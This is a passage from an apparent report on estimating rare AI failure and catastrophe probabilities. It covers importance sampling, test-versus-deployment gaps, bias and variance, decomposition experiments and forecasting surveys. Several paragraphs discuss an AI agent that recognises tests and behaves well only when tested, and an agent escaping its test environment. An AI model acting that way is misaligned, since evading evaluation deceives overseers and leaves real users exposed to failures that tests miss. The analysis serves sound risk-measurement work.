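| Yang and colleagues | Down to 1 in a billion | Sums of word probabilities | 128, after training | 95% of estimates typically within a factor of 15, for the rarest single words in GPT-2 |
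| Reichherzer and colleagues | About 3% to a few in 100,000 | Direct counts with at least five failures | 1,024 judged, plus an unjudged scan | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |

All these checks used models that are small by 2026 standards. The methods also need access to the model's weights or its full word probabilities, which developers have but most outside testers of commercial models don't.

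### When real use differs from the test

A precise estimate for the test queries can still be wrong for real ones. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of their harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewording.

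They then used 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the highest risks among the other 70%. But they divided the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request would have ended up in both groups, which is an easier test than predicting the risk of new requests.

A change in what users ask can affect the failure rate as much as a change in the model. Suppose a model fails once in a million ordinary queries and once in 1,000 difficult ones. If 1% of the test queries are difficult, the average failure rate is about 1 in 91,000. If 10% of real queries are difficult, it is about 1 in 9,900, so the test underestimates the failure rate by a factor of about nine. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release. This helps if future users resemble past ones, but attackers adapt to the model, and people find new uses for it as it improves.

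Errors by the judge that labels answers as failures can also distort the estimate. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, a model with a true failure rate of one in a million will seem to fail about 100 times as often as it does. A judge that misses a particular kind of harm makes the model seem to fail less often than it does. Importance sampling doesn't correct either error, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers.

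The gap is most serious if a model can recognize tests and behaves well only in them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its agent does this, and that such an agent would fail on one in 1,000 real tasks. However many tests the agent passes, the estimated failure rate can't fall below 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000, which means 50,000 expected failures in a billion real tasks. Passing tests raises the 5% estimate slightly, because a clean record is evidence against an agent that would sometimes fail in tests but not against one that behaves well whenever it is tested.

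Wu and Hilton describe a possible way around this, which they have not tested. The developer would create a mix of inputs wide enough that any input the model might receive in real use has at least a small probability of appearing in it. If one in 1,000 inputs in the mix comes from the same distribution as real ones, the failure rate in real use can be at most 1,000 times the rate for the mix. To show that the real rate is below one in a million, the developer would have to show that the mix's rate is below one in a billion. Methods for estimating such small probabilities could therefore be useful even for a model with far fewer than a billion users. The definition of failure would also have to be strict enough that the model couldn't satisfy it by accident on the strange inputs in the mix. The hardest part is producing inputs that match real use closely enough, since a model that can recognize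 tests may detect any remaining difference.

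## When an indirect estimate is better than a direct one

The indirect methods described so far each make up for missing data with an assumption. A fault tree relies on an assumed list of routes to a disaster, a severity curve requires large events to resemble small ones, and importance sampling requires an altered model to fail in the same ways as the original. Whether an indirect estimate is better than a direct one depends on how much uncertainty the extra data remove and how much error the assumption adds.

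### Variance and bias

An estimate can miss the truth by chance or systematically. Variance measures the chance part, which comes from small samples or the vagaries of one person's guess. Bias is the systematic part, the amount by which a method comes out too high or too low on average. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the truth, combines them:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

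An indirect estimate is therefore better if the variance it saves exceeds the squared bias that its linking model adds.

For rare events it is convenient to measure errors in powers of ten, so that an error of 1 means a tenfold miss in either direction. Suppose an expert's direct guess at a yearly accident rate has no bias but a standard deviation of 1.5, which is a factor of about 30. An indirect estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.7, a factor of five. But its model leaves out some routes to an accident, which makes it too low by 0.8, a factor of about six. The mean squared errors are

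- direct: 1.5² = 2.25
- indirect: 0.7² + 0.8² = 1.13

The indirect estimate has half the error of the direct one. It would lose its advantage only if its bias exceeded √(2.25 − 0.49), or 1.33 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 21.

Direct estimates improve quickly once the event has occurred a few times. A direct estimate from k independent events has a standard deviation of roughly 0.43/√k powers of ten. With four events, the standard deviation is about 0.22 and the mean squared error is about 0.05. The indirect estimate has about ten times as much variance, and its bias adds further error. Indirect estimates are therefore most useful for parameters with few events or none.

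### Composite estimates

An analyst doesn't have to choose one estimate. If the errors are independent and the direct estimate has no bias, the best weight for the indirect estimate is

2.25 / (2.25 + 1.13) ≈ 2/3

The mixture has a mean squared error of 0.75, lower than either estimate alone. If the direct estimate is 1 in 1,000 and the indirect one is 1 in 100,000, the mixture is about 1 in 21,500. Mixing helps less if the errors are correlated, perhaps because the same expert supplied both estimates. If the chance errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best mixture has a mean squared error of 0.97.

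This mixture is a weighted geometric mean, which can badly understate a risk when the estimates come from rival theories. Here the estimates are two noisy measurements of one quantity, so the geometric mean is a reasonable centre. An analyst calculating an expected loss still has to allow for the remaining uncertainty. If the errors are roughly normal on this scale, a mean squared error of 0.75 makes the average risk about seven times the centre, or 1 in 2,900.

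Mixtures of direct and indirect estimates became common in small-area statistics, which produces figures for places where a national survey interviews only a few people. A direct estimate of a county's unemployment rate from so few interviews is noisy. An indirect estimate might apply national rates for each age group to the county's population, which reduces the noise but ignores whatever is unusual about the county. Statisticians give the direct estimate more weight in counties with larger samples. In 1979 Robert Fay and Roger Herriot described an influential method of this kind for estimating incomes in American places with fewer than 1,000 residents.

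With many places, statisticians can also measure the error of the indirect method without knowing the true values. If the errors are independent, the average squared gap between the direct and indirect estimates equals the sum of their mean squared errors. With the numbers above, that average would be 3.38. Subtracting the direct estimates' share of 2.25, which is calculated from the sample sizes, leaves 1.13 for the indirect ones.

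For a single AI catastrophe, there is only one gap between the direct and indirect estimates, and it could be almost any size by chance. If the two estimates happened to agree exactly, the subtraction would give the indirect estimate an error of −2.25, which is impossible. An analyst could instead apply her model to 30 kinds of moderate AI failure with good records and see how far off its estimates are. That would show the model's bias for moderate failures, which might differ from its bias for catastrophes.

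When the bias is unknown, a mixture of the direct and indirect estimates is safer than the indirect estimate alone. A mixture with two-thirds of the weight on the indirect estimate is better than the direct estimate until the bias reaches a factor of about 100, compared with 21 for the indirect estimate alone.

### Experiments on splitting up a question

Direct guesses are often biased too. Experiments on human judgement show when splitting a question into parts reduces or increases the total error.

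Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, compared direct and decomposed estimates from 151 students at the Wharton School. Half the students answered questions directly, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The others estimated the parts, including how many people smoked, how much they smoked and how many cigarettes a pound of tobacco makes, and the researchers did the arithmetic. Decomposition had a lower median error in 11 of 13 comparisons, tied in one and was slightly worse in the other. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

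Decomposition made little difference when students already knew roughly what the answer was. For the number of American families, both methods typically gave answers within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Decomposition helped most on the hardest question, which asked how many postcards Philadelphia students had written for a radio contest. But even these much better estimates could still be useless, since the median decomposed answer was wrong by a factor of 148 in one group and 185 in another.

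*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested whether decomposition helps mainly with very large, unfamiliar numbers. The researchers recruited 280 people through a student newspaper and asked about ten quantities. Decomposition was more accurate for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but less accurate for three of the four smaller ones. The paper reports a roughly 20-fold improvement for the large numbers, but that figure comes from subtracting one error ratio from another. Dividing the ratios gives a typical improvement of about fourfold.

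The table shows how the answers to three of the questions changed. The ranges cover the middle half of the answers, and the errors are geometric means.

| Question | Correct answer | Direct answers | Decomposed answers | Error factor, direct | Error factor, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 10,000 to 2 million | 2.5 to 5.8 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Athletic shoes made per year, pairs | 23 million | 1 to 100 million | 56 to 690 million | 20 | 16 |
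| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 2,000 to 20,000 | 4,000 to 550,000 | 4.9 | 47 |

Most direct guesses of the area of the United States were far too low, and decomposition reduced both the bias and the spread. On the shoe question, it narrowed the spread but pushed most answers too high, so the error barely fell. On the immigrant question, it increased the bias and the spread. MacGregor and Armstrong found that people were as uncertain about each part of the immigrant question as about the total, and that their errors in the parts were related. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later chapter by MacGregor, warns that multiplying parts is especially sensitive to related errors.

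Similar conditions mattered for forecasts of trends. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum split 12 yearly series, such as airline accidents and cigarette production, into parts. They expected this to help when each part responded to forces pushing in one direction and was fairly easy to forecast. In the nine series that at least partly met these conditions, splitting cut the error by more than half. In the other three it had little effect. This suggests forecasting AI accidents by projecting the number of uses and the failure rate per use separately, since use may rise while the failure rate falls.

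### Direct judgements of tiny probabilities

MacGregor and Armstrong expected decomposition to help with very small numbers too, but they tested only large ones. People do have trouble judging small probabilities directly. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says the institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. When the researchers showed the same people a list of rare events with known probabilities and asked again, the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

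The answers fell by a factor of 600,000, although nobody had learned anything new about AI. The lower figure isn't necessarily better. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it, so they may have meant only that the risk was very small. The institute had not yet tried the exercise with experts or superforecasters, whose answers might be more stable.

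Reference probabilities can also improve an answer. In the interview, Rodriguez first put the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger recalled the correct figure as about 1 in 50,000. Rodriguez could reason from lightning to stings because she knew something about how people die from each, but no such comparison is available for extinction by AI.

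Karger said that researchers had very little evidence on how accurately people forecast rare events. When an event with a one-in-a-billion chance doesn't happen, researchers can't tell from that whether a forecast of 1% was worse than a forecast of one in a million. They can instead test people on rare causes of death whose frequencies are known. They could ask some people for the probability directly and others for the component probabilities, and give each group several answer formats. That would test whether decomposition improves estimates of tiny probabilities, at least where a base rate exists.

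### AI forecasters and conditional questions

AI forecasters do well on ordinary questions, but an indirect estimate mostly needs answers to conditional ones, such as how likely an AI agent is to cause a blackout if it has already escaped its test environment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's test, the AI forecasters that did worse on conditional questions seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. Until newer tests show improvement, their direct forecasts deserve more trust than a chain built from their conditional ones.

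An analyst can check conditional forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 30% chance to an agent escaping this year. It puts the chance of a blackout at 40% if an agent escapes and 10% if none does. Together these imply

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%

If the same forecaster puts the overall chance of a blackout at 10%, at least one of its four answers must be wrong. The answers could be consistent and still be wrong, but an inconsistency is a good reason not to use them in a longer chain.

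A conditional forecast also differs from a causal one. Governments may be most likely to restrict AI after a serious accident. A later catastrophe could then be more probable in worlds with restrictions than in worlds without them, even if the restrictions reduce the danger. Someone estimating the probability of a chain of events needs the conditional probability, while a government choosing a policy needs the causal effect.

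One way to approximate the causal effect is to add conditions, such as whether an accident came first. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a human panel to assess, but an AI can assess them with more computing. The institute's researchers are studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and observe the result. This lets them measure causal effects exactly, though skill at forecasting a game may not carry over to the real world.

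### A coherence check on two surveys

Forecasts from different panels can contradict one another too. If every event that meets one definition also meets a broader one, the broader event can't be less probable. By the calculation in the first section, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecasts imply a 15.5% chance by 2031 of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the superforecasters' medians imply 17.5%.

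The other survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, was led by MIT researchers and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. The table shows the average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 for five of the 24 areas. "Business as usual" means no additional measures against AI risks, while "pragmatic mitigations" means cost-effective efforts by companies and governments.

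| Risk area | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the 18 areas above 10% would give more than an 80% chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent. If they overlapped as much as possible, with the same catastrophes counted in many areas, the chance would still be 21.5%. The researchers didn't ask for this joint probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. But a disaster with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage would seem to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, so that panel's 15.5% looks too low.

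Differences between the surveys explain at least part of the gap. The Delphi scale also covers harms such as the collapse of democracy, which need not kill anyone or have a measurable price. It seems to count gradual losses too, because the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after noticing that some risks already exceeded $10 billion a year. Gradual losses from cybercrime alone could reach $100 billion. If AI progress is slow, the institute's experts expect annual cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from $25 billion in 2026 to $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion by 2031. Linear interpolation gives a total of about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. If AI were responsible for 60% of that, the losses would pass $100 billion without any single large event.

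The Delphi study also reports means, while the institute reports medians. If 80% of experts say 5% and the rest say 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is 16%. The comparison also depends on the scenario. With pragmatic mitigations, the highest estimate for any area is 12%, which is compatible with 15.5% if the areas overlap enough.

How much these differences explain depends mainly on that overlap. If the areas overlap almost completely, only about 28% of the probability in the highest area needs to come from harms that the institute's question leaves out. If 18 areas at 10% are independent, each can contribute only about 0.9 percentage points of qualifying events before the total exceeds 15.5%, so more than 90% of the catastrophic outcomes would have to be gradual or intangible. Neither survey asked about overlap, but related causes and gradual losses make the first case more plausible.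 The two sets of numbers shouldn't be averaged, because they describe different things.

Definitions don't explain every such gap. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median forecast for *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* was 75% for an event causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. For a version of the question with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, forecasters gave 25% in December 2024. That forecast had risen to 40% by October 2025, according to a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023).

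Any event that counts under that second version would also meet the institute's looser thresholds, and the institute's question isn't limited to malfunctions. The institute's experts should therefore have given the higher probability, but theirs was lower. Their other forecasts imply that an extra year would add about four percentage points, which still leaves their estimate below 25%. The Metaculus question had only 36 forecasters in December 2024, but at least one group must be wrong about the probability or have misunderstood its question.

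Forecasters sometimes misunderstand questions. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that experts on the institute's panel probably misread a different question because it was long and complicated. The institute reworded its document but maintained that the problem didn't affect its main findings. The money threshold can also largely determine the answer to a question that seems to be about deaths. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* notes that forecasters gave a higher probability to a disaster with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage than to one with 100,000 deaths. It attributes this to the money threshold and to the wider range of causes that counted.

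### Choosing between the methods

The following conditions help with the choice, though the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

- Use a direct estimate when the event has occurred several times under similar conditions, or when the people judging it already know the quantity well. For smaller quantities in the experiment by MacGregor and Armstrong, decomposition usually increased the error.
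- Use an indirect estimate when the direct one is little better than a guess and people know the parts better than the whole. Across the experiments that MacGregor and Armstrong ran or reanalysed, decomposition was more accurate for 14 of 15 large, uncertain quantities. Nobody has shown the same for tiny probabilities.
- Combine them when both have a real basis and their errors come from different sources. Small-area statisticians can check such mixtures against a full census. For AI catastrophes, the weights remain a matter of judgement.
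- Look for a mistake before combining estimates that are very far apart. With the errors assumed at the start of this section, a typical gap is 1.8 powers of ten. A gap of four, or 10,000-fold, would more likely mean that the estimates use different definitions or that the linking model is wrong.
- Ask for a direct estimate in more than one format. If the answers differ by several powers of ten, as the public's did for extinction, give the direct estimate very little weight.
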